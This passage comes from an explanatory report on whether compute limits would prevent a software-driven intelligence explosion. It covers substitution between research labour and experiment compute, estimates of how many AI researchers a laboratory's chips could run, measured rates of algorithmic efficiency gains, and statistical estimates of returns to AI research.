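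In the comments under another copy of the note, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, one reader tested the formula by applying it to three or four years earlier, when laboratories had perhaps a hundredth of the compute. Suppose σ is 0.71, today's inputs are in balance, and the number of researchers was the same then. The formula implies that compute was already so scarce that an unlimited supply of researchers would have raised research effort by only about 44%. If there were a tenth as many researchers then as now, research effort would have risen about 2.3-fold. The commenter thought it obvious that more labour would have brought serious returns at the time.

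The same commenter estimated that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and labour by three or four. If the two were strong complements, adding more of one of them should by now be worth almost nothing, yet laboratories pay heavily for both. Another commenter replied that compute had also become vastly cheaper relative to wages, so laboratories would use much more compute per researcher even if σ were fairly low. Estimating σ requires comparing the change in the ratio of compute to labour with the change in their relative prices. Davidson still found the first commenter's argument compelling against the simple formula, and raised his estimate of σ because of it.

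His published range for ρ is −0.2 to 0, which corresponds to a σ between 0.83 and 1. He expects compute to matter little in the early stages of an explosion and a lot after labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. The table suggests it would matter sooner, because at σ = 0.83 a thousandfold increase in labour yields only a third of the effort that it would at σ = 1.

Davidson gives a 10–40% chance of a software explosion despite compute limits. He defines an explosion as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware, so an acceleration well short of that could still be very fast. He isn't sure he disagrees with Epoch AI about the conclusion, and both consider such an explosion less likely than not.

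### Experiments that grow with the models

The argument so far uses the amount of experiment compute as a measure of the number of experiments. But Davidson points out that if algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability. Both inputs to research then grow, even though the stock of chips stays the same. Of his replies, this one most weakens the argument from manufacturing, because it removes the fixed input that the ceiling depends on.

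The counter-reply is that laboratories need experiments close to the frontier, which advances as software improves. Suppose a laboratory's research chips can run 100 experiments a month, each using 1% of the compute in its largest training run. If its software becomes twice as efficient, it could repeat those experiments with half the compute and run 200 a month. But its next frontier model will also get twice as much out of the same training compute. If a useful test of ideas for that model still needs 1% of the compute in the final run, the laboratory can still run only 100 a month.

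Whitfill and Wu express this as:

E = x · (research compute / training compute)

Their model replaces K in the production function with E, the number of near-frontier experiments. Better algorithms raise the effective value of both kinds of compute in the same proportion, so the ratio between them doesn't change. The factor x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If a run a thousandth of full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. However large x is, it changes the conditions for an explosion only if it rises over time. A huge workforce of cheap AI labour could raise it by learning to predict the results of large runs from smaller and smaller ones.

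History is an imperfect guide to how far this could go. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a University of Chicago researcher describes their group's review of past algorithmic advances. The group found that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest advances, and couldn't have just scaled them up from smaller versions. But those researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to look for methods that used less.

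Davidson argues that the near-frontier version wrongly predicts a slowdown in software progress over the past decade. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute in that time, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet software progress did not slow. One of his commenters objected that an individual laboratory might still have run as many of these experiments as before by spending more on them as its models grew. OpenAI's recent spending doesn't settle the matter, because its research budget rose in 2025 while its largest training run shrank.

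Davidson conceded in the discussion of his note that the near-frontier version fits the record better than the simple version. He roughly guessed that the number of near-frontier experiments per laboratory has stayed level or fallen a little over the decade, while effective labour has grown about tenfold. At σ = 0.71, this would make compute scarcer, but extra researchers would still help, which is roughly what laboratories report.

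Davidson thinks the strongest argument against a compute bottleneck is a thought experiment. Imagine a company with the same chips as OpenAI, but whose employees think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. It would surely make much slower progress. If labour matters that much below today's level, it would be an odd coincidence for it to stop mattering just above. Anyone who thinks the bottleneck starts there has to accept that coincidence, and also that extra chips would be nearly worthless to the slow company because it couldn't use the ones it had. Davidson doubts this, because the company could spend the chips on automated searches or run all its tests at full scale.

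The value of σ depends on what counts as the second input. Whitfill and Wu fitted both versions of the model to data from four laboratories and estimated that raw compute is a substitute for labour, but near-frontier experiments are a strong complement to it.

### When better software improves both inputs

A production function describes how inputs combine at one moment, but an explosion depends on how improvements build up over time. Extra researchers might achieve little this month, but their discoveries could let the same chips support more useful research next year. An alternative "constant-compute" model focuses on this build-up. It fixes the physical chips from the start and tracks how much each improvement in software raises the value of experiments and of AI researchers.

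Suppose each doubling of software quality multiplies the useful experiments per chip by 2^m and the research labour per chip by 2^n. If σ is 1, and the exponents on experiments and labour are p and q, the growth law becomes:

growth rate of A = C · A^(mp + nq − β)

The constant C depends on the number of chips and how the laboratory divides them. Progress accelerates if mp + nq is larger than β.

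For example, if the earlier λ of 1.40 is split equally, p and q are both 0.70. Assume that β is still 1.01 and that n is 1, so that better software expands the AI workforce in full proportion. If better software doesn't increase the number of useful experiments, m is 0. The left side is then 0.70, which is less than 1.01, and progress slows. If better software increases the number of useful experiments as fast as it expands the AI workforce, m is 1, the left side is 1.40, and progress accelerates exactly as it did in the model without compute. The threshold is an m of about 0.44, which means that each doubling of software quality has to bring at least 44% of a doubling in the number of useful experiments.

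The test is stricter if σ is below 1, because the slower-growing input eventually limits the growth of research effort. With the same numbers, both m and n would then have to exceed 0.72. But if m and n are equal, σ makes no difference. Labour and experiments grow at the same rate, so labour never becomes abundant relative to experiments and the ceiling keeps rising.

A σ of 0.7 therefore doesn't rule out an explosion by itself. The argument from manufacturing works only if m is also small, and the near-frontier argument amounts to claiming that m is zero. Nobody has measured m directly. There is no good precedent for n either, since discoveries in most fields don't make researchers more productive. The constant-compute model also leaves out the possibility that larger machines would reveal ideas that no small experiment could.

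### How many AI researchers the chips could run

The models so far treat the AI workforce as though it cost no experiments, but AI researchers run on chips too. Chan, Winter and colleagues base their figure of millions of AI researchers on tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the calculation treats as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives:

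10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

That is 20 million researchers. The number could be anywhere from 2 million to 200 million if the figure for tokens per working day is off by up to a factor of ten in either direction.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which estimated a median of 7 million digital workers at the time of GPT-5, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s for running models, enough for about 10^25 operations a day. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, this would produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate calculation from ChatGPT's traffic gave about 20 trillion, and combining the two gave a median of 19 trillion.

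It is harder to estimate how many tokens equal a day's work, and Epoch AI tried two methods. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which implies 80 million workers. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. An older method, which compares the chips' operations with those of a human brain, gives about 100,000 workers.

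Real use of AI agents suggests that the larger estimates may be too high. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports that OpenAI's researchers typically use about $600 worth of tokens a day. That would be 60 million tokens, rather than 500,000, at the $10 per million that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-5. The comparison is loose because prices differ between models and kinds of token, and a researcher's agents may do more than one person's work in a day.

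Even the lower estimates are large compared with the few thousand people who now do this research, but a laboratory might not be able to use that many AI researchers productively. The estimates assume that they take up all of its inference compute, which leaves none for customers. The AI researchers would also have little compute for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 620,000 H100s left for training and experiments. Shared among 7 million AI researchers, that would give each one about two hours a day on a single chip, whereas 3,000 human researchers would each have about 200 chips all day.

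A laboratory short of experiments would not divide its chips this way. Suppose it could get 1,000 times today's labour by running AI researchers on all its chips. If σ is 0.71 and a is 0.5, it does best to run AI researchers on about 12% of the chips and experiments on the rest, which raises research effort 3.6-fold. If σ is 1, an even split is best, and effort rises about 16-fold. AI 2027's guess that experiments would use 3.5 to 7 times as much compute as the AI researchers is close to the split at σ = 0.71. How laboratories divide their chips as AI labour gets cheaper could therefore become evidence about σ.

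### Efficiency and capability

As noted earlier, many mediocre researchers may not equal one genius, so counting AI researchers by tokens can mislead. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) addresses this by dividing research into many complementary tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. A software explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

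If AI becomes more efficient but not more capable, the tasks that still need people limit research capacity. Tadepalli sets the elasticity between tasks at 0.61. At that value, if AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can't raise research capacity above 5.9 times what the human staff could do alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. When only capability improves, the limit rises, but the laboratory can't get near it because the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks.

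Tadepalli expresses the two requirements as returns, each of which has to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research input

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research input)

In these formulas, σ is the elasticity between tasks, not between labour and experiments. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The formula uses logarithmic growth rates, which are 0.92 and 0.86, so the efficiency returns are 1.07, barely above the threshold.

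Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. The resulting capability returns are 3.45, well above 1.

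These numbers are uncertain. The efficiency rate is a weighted average of four estimates that run from 0.09 to 1.17. The 60% figure depends on 15 tasks that take people more than four hours, none longer than 18.5 hours. To account for the uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. He cautions that this is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Knowing its true rate of growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%.

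The efficiency result also depends on how one treats compute. Tadepalli divides by the growth of research staff alone. If past progress also depended on growing experiment compute, research input grew at about 1.15 a year instead of 0.86, a rate he uses as the top of his range. The efficiency returns would then be 0.80, too low for an explosion.

The only compute in Tadepalli's model is the inference compute that runs AI researchers, so the 49% applies to a lab that never runs short of experiments. If experiments complement labour, an explosion also requires the number of useful experiments to grow fast enough on the same chips. With this third condition added, the share of simulations that meet all three can't be higher than 49%.

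## How fast AI software has improved, and how much of the gain depended on scale

The 17-month calculation assumed that training efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months. The growth rate of efficiency was also the number most worth knowing in Tadepalli's simulations. Researchers have to infer it from models' release dates, approximate training compute, and test results. If a model from 2025 matches one from 2024 and took a third of the compute to train, algorithmic efficiency has tripled, provided nothing else changed. Exact matches are rare, so researchers fit a curve relating capability to compute and date across many models, then use it to estimate how much less compute is needed to reach the same capability a year later.

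### The threefold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law that DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

L = L₀ + P/N^u + Q/D^v

Here L is the model's average error when it predicts the next token, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens in its training text. L₀ is the error that no model can avoid. The other two terms are the errors that come from the model's finite size and its finite training data.

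In the equation, better algorithms have the same effect as giving the model more parameters (N) and more training tokens (D), and these "effective" quantities grow exponentially over time. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. So if a year of research makes each parameter and each token count for 1.7 times as much, the compute needed for the same error falls by a factor of 1.7 × 1.7, or about 2.9. This is close to the overall result that the compute needed halved about every eight months, a fall of a little under threefold a year.

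Over the whole period, this is a gain of about 22,000-fold. Training compute grew about 10 million-fold over roughly the same years, so more of the progress came from bigger runs than from better algorithms. Because compute and algorithmic efficiency rose together, their effects are hard to separate statistically. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this could shrink the 22,000-fold estimate by about a factor of ten.

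### A worked example on one scale of capability

Prediction error is a narrow measure, and most benchmarks are useful only for a year or two before models reach the top score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale, which they fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it, and the score rises along an S-shaped curve as the model's capability increases. Epoch AI maintains a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. On the original scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

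They then related capability, C, to training compute, F:

C = k · ln F + b

The slope k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same recipe. Only three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, had enough data, and their average k was 0.168. With k fixed at this value, each model's b can be calculated from its capability and compute. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year.

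If b rises by 0.297, k · ln F must fall by 0.297 to keep capability the same. Since k is 0.168, ln F falls by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, and the compute needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 5.9. A level of capability that takes 6 × 10^24 operations one year therefore takes about 10^24 the next. This sixfold yearly gain is equivalent to a doubling every 4.6 months, nearly the same pace that the 17-month calculation starts from.

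The equation also gives a rough estimate of progress on fixed compute. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 a year. Algorithms account for about 0.30 of that, and the remaining 0.25 would take a 4.5-fold yearly increase in training compute, which is close to the actual trend. If training compute were frozen and everything else stayed the same, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take about three and a half years instead of two. The dispute is about whether everything else would stay the same.

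The estimate is uncertain because k comes from twelve models. LLaMA 2 has a k of 0.20, which implies a fourfold yearly gain, while LLaMA 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which implies about twentyfold. A lower k means that compute adds less capability, so more of the progress is attributed to algorithms. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 value but had no strong reason to drop it, and their full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold a year. They also assume that k is constant, which means a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one, but they didn't have the data to test this.

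### Catching up is faster

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, reports a much larger number in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper uses models from 2023 to 2025 and a combined benchmark score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each score, it measures how fast training compute fell across the models that set a new low for reaching that score. The median across scores is a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average is nearly 60-fold.

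A reader objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Their developers were widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so anyone who matched them later would seem to have made a big advance. When the author excluded both models, the weighted average dropped from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The reader then withdrew that part of the objection.

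The reader's other complaint is stronger. The method implies that the compute needed to reach a score of 45 fell about 30,000-fold a year, while the compute needed to reach 50 fell only twofold. AI research could not have differed that much between two neighbouring scores, so the method is very sensitive to which few models happen to lie near each score. The author's overall guess was a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

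| Estimate | Models | What stays the same | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | Error in predicting text | about 3× |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | To late 2025 | Capability across 38 benchmarks | 6× (1–50×) |
| Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | To late 2025 | Capability across 38 benchmarks | 9× (3–40×) |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Combined benchmark score | 16–60× |

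These numbers conflict less than they seem to. The threefold figure covers only pre-training, while the sixfold and ninefold figures also count what developers do to a model afterwards. The MIRI figure is for followers. Unlike a leader, they know that the target is reachable and can train a small model on a larger model's answers (distillation). Later models may also have had more training aimed at the benchmarks.

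A software-driven intelligence explosion would depend on how fast the leading laboratory improves, and that laboratory has no stronger model to learn from. The 16- to 60-fold figure is therefore useful for estimating how quickly dangerous abilities might spread to smaller developers, but much less useful for estimating how quickly a leading laboratory could improve using its own chips.

### Gains from after pre-training

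Data that OpenAI published in November 2026 help to separate the contribution of pre-training from the rest. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, before any later training. Log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Lower is better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would score 0.69.

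By this measure GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. Anthropic's data look similar. According to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pre-training error but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index.

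So a good part of the recent "efficiency" gain comes largely from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, and from letting the model think longer before it answers, rather than from more efficient pre-training. An estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues equates the move to reasoning models with a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. But those models need more inference compute for every answer, and none of the efficiency estimates subtract it. That extra compute matters a great deal to a laboratory that wants to run millions of AI researchers on a fixed set of chips.

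The same shift seems to explain why AI capabilities began improving faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, also from Epoch AI, finds that three of four measures accelerated at about the time reasoning models arrived. The exception is a test that gives models only five attempts at a piece of code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions.

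Pre-training progress has since sped up too. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's series. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This means the typical probability given to the right token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

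This does not establish a sevenfold acceleration in software, because OpenAI plotted the models by date, whereas Raschka would like to see training compute on the horizontal axis. Larger training runs, better algorithms or more code in the training text could each have produced the drop. The test set is also small, and Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement.

### Small training runs and scarce compute

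Every estimate of efficiency depends on knowing how much compute each model took, and the leading developers mostly keep that secret. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) notes that outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30 and that almost none exist for the leading models of the past year. In the equation above, an error that large shifts a model's estimated algorithmic quality by 0.57, or about two years of algorithmic progress.

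In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan also reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates of training compute have typically been too high. If so, outsiders have underestimated recent algorithmic progress. The 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

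Kaplan also regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two views are compatible because 10^26 operations is a small amount for a leading laboratory. At the rate Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI's inference chips, a fleet as large as OpenAI's at the end of 2025 could perform that many in about three days. Runs of that size can account for only a small part of Anthropic's compute bill, which Josh You put at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The rest goes to serving customers and to research.

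A model's compute total also leaves out some of the research compute that went into making it. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists distillation, generating synthetic data and training reward models (which grade another model's answers) as work that can use significant compute but that official counts often omit. With distillation, a model can need little training compute because the laboratory has already used much more to train the model it learns from.

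Algorithmic gains may still depend on compute for research. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10^26 operations this year and a much better one with the same number next year. All of the improvement counts as algorithmic, because training compute didn't change. But if the laboratory ran 10,000 experiments to find the better algorithms, it might have missed much of the gain with half as many research chips. Kaplan was describing final training runs in his statement about algorithms and research in his statement about compute.

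Anthropic's figures bear on Whitfill and Wu's argument about near-frontier experiments. A laboratory whose research compute grows several-fold a year while its training runs stay modest can run more and more experiments close to full size. That may have been happening at Anthropic, although its runs could have grown while staying under the upper limit of 10^26, and the largest models may be exceptions. If it was happening, Anthropic made its recent software progress while these experiments were becoming more plentiful, whereas a laboratory with a fixed set of chips and growing models would be able to run fewer of them.

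### Taking old improvements out again

All these estimates treat algorithmic progress as one quantity. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions this progress came from. They built small language models, removed or replaced one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

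They tested five kinds of improvement to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models: activation functions (the simple non-linear step inside each layer), ways of encoding word order, normalization (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range), learning-rate schedules, and optimizers (the rules for adjusting parameters). Most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the learning-rate schedules made almost no difference.

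The efficiency gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues compared their modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that was standard before the Transformer arrived in 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. They then added published estimates for improvements they couldn't test well: better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. This brought the total to about 76-fold, far below the 22,000-fold gain they were trying to explain.

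So they repeated the comparison at several sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. A Transformer without the later improvements got better with scale at nearly the same rate as a modern one, so those improvements cut the compute needed by about the same factor at every size tested. The LSTM fell further behind as the models grew. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy error target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

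Gundlach and colleagues found another improvement of this kind by calculation. In 2020, OpenAI's scaling laws paper, led by Jared Kaplan, advised developers to put most of their extra compute into bigger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that they should increase model size and data in equal proportion. The two approaches perform about the same at small scale, but the newer one's advantage grows with the size of the training run.

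Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives the following breakdown. The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

| Source of the gain | Saving in compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| From the 2020 recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Improvements that help equally at every size | 2.6× | 12% |
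| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

By this reconstruction, 88% of the gain came from two changes whose value depends on scale. For models trained with only 10^16 operations, algorithms improved perhaps 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law would bring.

The table extrapolates five orders of magnitude beyond the data, since the largest Transformer in the experiment would take about 10^17 operations to train by Chinchilla's rule of thumb. Changing the measured gap between the two slopes by 25% in either direction alters the multiples, but the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain. A bigger worry is that researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have hardly tried with LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

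### Replies about data and hidden recipes

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a later essay, accepts the finding and uses it to argue that the field took two years to correct the 2020 recipe because the mistake probably did little harm until training runs became very large.

A commenter disagrees in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*. The main example is DeepMind's Gopher models from 2021, which matched the Cerebras-GPT and Pythia models from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, with about a tenth of the compute. They did this even though Gopher used the older scaling recipe, and its paper describes no algorithm that would obviously explain the advantage. The commenter adds that Muon, a newer optimizer, is worth about a factor of two by itself.

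The Gopher example is only one benchmark, but it shows that a tenfold difference can come from undocumented choices, most likely in the data. An experiment that removes published inventions one by one will miss that difference. Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on data, and their total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, which leaves room for a gain of this size. They also cite a September 2026 argument by Patel and Han that pre-training progress comes mostly from data. If that's right, the share of progress that depends on scale could be well below 88%. But better data might itself help large models more than small ones.

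### What would be left on a fixed set of chips

Scale dependence can make efficiency seem to grow when nobody has invented anything. Suppose the factor by which an idea from 2017 cuts compute doubles with every tenfold increase in the size of the training run. Training compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so it rises tenfold about every 20 months. Efficiency measured against the old method then doubles every 20 months. In a real case from Gundlach and colleagues, mixture-of-experts Transformers on the historical compute trend gain about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with ordinary Transformers, because they are always twice as efficient as those.

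This kind of growth would stop as soon as compute stopped growing. Past software progress therefore depended partly on bigger training runs, and a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips should expect slower progress than the historical trend suggests.

It would lose less than the 88% might suggest. A laboratory that can already train with 10^26 operations would get the full benefit, at that scale, of an innovation as important as the Transformer as soon as it found one. It would lose the extra gains that its existing ideas would bring at larger scales, and possibly some new ideas whose benefits appear only in larger runs than it can carry out.

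The second loss matters less if small experiments can reveal which ideas will scale. Gundlach and colleagues think this is hard, since a major advance may look modest or even harmful in a small model. But their own experiment is evidence that it can be done. They detected the Transformer's steeper slope with models of at most 29 million parameters, which take very little compute to train by today's standards. If their extrapolation is reliable, a set of small runs would have been enough to identify the Transformer as a major advance. A vast AI workforce could run that kind of test on every new idea. The Chinchilla correction would have been harder to find this way, because it made hardly any difference at small sizes.

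Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume a much stronger dependence on compute in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, algorithmic progress depends on spending on compute, so a compute slowdown reduces capability growth twice, through smaller training runs and slower algorithmic progress. They point out that compute and METR's time horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, as their model would predict. But both trends would also be consistent with algorithms improving independently of compute. The model also rules out a software-only explosion by construction, so its forecasts can't be evidence against one.

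The scale-dependent account fits the events of 2026 less well than it fits the decade before 2023. If Anthropic advanced the frontier with training runs below 10^26 operations, it probably relied more on new methods than on older ones whose benefits grow with scale. Compute could still have driven progress through the experiments that found the new methods.

How much of the gain depended on growing compute affects how fast any acceleration would be, as well as whether one happens. In the 17-month calculation, every stage lengthens in proportion to the first doubling. If half of today's pace of software progress depends on growing compute, the first doubling on fixed chips would take nine months instead of 4.5, and progress would reach ten times its current pace after about 34 months, even if r stayed at 1.39. The same dependence can also affect the value of r, because researchers estimate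 it from efficiency series like these.

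## Statistical estimates from the record of past research

To estimate r, researchers compare an efficiency series of this kind with a measure of the effort behind it. If software improves at a steady rate while research labour grows at a steady rate, the extra labour must be just making up for the rising difficulty of new ideas. In the growth law, this happens when λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of software, so:

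r = λ/β = growth rate of software / growth rate of research labour

Both rates are logarithmic. If training efficiency triples every year while the number of researchers doubles, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6.

Two steady trends are enough to estimate only the ratio r = λ/β. A λ of 1.40 with a β of 1.01 fits them as well as a λ of 0.70 with a β of 0.505. The λ in the 17-month calculation can therefore be implausibly high even if r is right, but the calculation would then overstate the acceleration.

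### Counting authors

Chan, Winter and colleagues took their λ and β from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r in 2025 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Ho and Whitfill took software growth from existing estimates for each field and labour growth from an index of scientific publications. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe the labour measure as the number of unique authors, but Ho and Whitfill describe it as the number of papers, which gives more weight to productive researchers.

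| Field | 90% interval for r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.38–2.71 |
| Language models | 1.07–3.21 |

The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the one for language models is the highest. At face value, they suggest acceleration, but only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

The intervals are wide partly because Ho and Whitfill had only one average rate of software progress for each field, not a yearly series. They used a Bayesian method, which starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it with the data. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) recommend this approach when data are limited, but they warn that no statistical technique can fully make up for bad measurements or a wrong model.

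Research effort is hard to measure, partly because fields borrow ideas from one another. Language models rely on residual connections, shortcuts that let a signal skip layers of the network. This idea owes a lot to computer vision, so a count of language researchers leaves out people who contributed to it. If effort in the omitted fields grew more slowly than in the counted one, total effort also grew more slowly and the true r is higher than the estimate, while faster growth would make it lower. Ho and Whitfill suspect that estimates of r based only on company figures are too low, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than company research.

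The choice of efficiency series matters even more. The September version of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the return to research at about 1, since both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. But it also lists an estimate of tenfold yearly efficiency growth, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which would raise the return to 2.1 with the same inputs.

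The inputs may have sped up too. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. They leave this out because they don't know how much laboratories spend on such inference, and because their efficiency estimate is from 2024. Combining the latest rate of software progress with an older rate of growth in effort will make r too high.

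### The threefold cut

Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure of effort that includes compute. They estimated that OpenAI's compute had grown about 3.7-fold a year since late 2022 and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency tripled each year. In natural logarithms, these annual growth rates are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1.

Ho and Whitfill combined staff and compute using weights based on spending. If a laboratory minimises its costs, compute's share of the research budget, expressed as a fraction, equals the percentage by which research effort rises when compute rises by 1%. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, so compute's share was 59%. Counting only research staff, and including equity pay and a broader set of R&D costs, raises the share to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill used the average of the two estimates, about two thirds.

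| Inputs | Calculation | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 1.1 / 0.85 | 1.29 |
| Staff and compute | 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) | about 0.95 |
| Labour alone, with compute fixed | 0.95 × 0.33 | 0.32 |

The last row shows the returns after the threefold cut. On a fixed set of chips, a growing AI workforce increases only the labour part of research effort. If σ is 1, that part has a third of the weight, so the returns fall to a third. The central estimates for the three fields drop from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.63. Only the interval for language models still extends above 1, to 1.07.

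The OpenAI figures suggest that the threefold cut may be too small for estimates from years when compute was also growing. If author counts measure only people, some of the progress attributed to them came from extra chips. Correcting for this lowers the OpenAI figure from 1.29 to 0.95, and applying the threefold cut as well makes the total reduction fourfold.

The cut also assumes that better software doesn't increase the number of useful experiments a chip can run. For language models, with an r of 1.9, progress would still accelerate if each doubling of software quality brought at least 29% of a doubling in useful experiments. With an r of 1.2, the figure would have to be at least 75%. With OpenAI's 0.95, progress would slow down even at 100%. Ho and Whitfill's arithmetic is right, but whether r falls below 1 depends on how many more useful experiments better software lets a chip run,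 which none of these data measure.

### Estimating σ from what laboratories bought

The threefold cut also assumes that σ is 1. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of four laboratories: DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Their panel has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

They compare how much research compute a laboratory has per employee with the price of compute relative to wages. A laboratory that minimises its costs should follow this rule:

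ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

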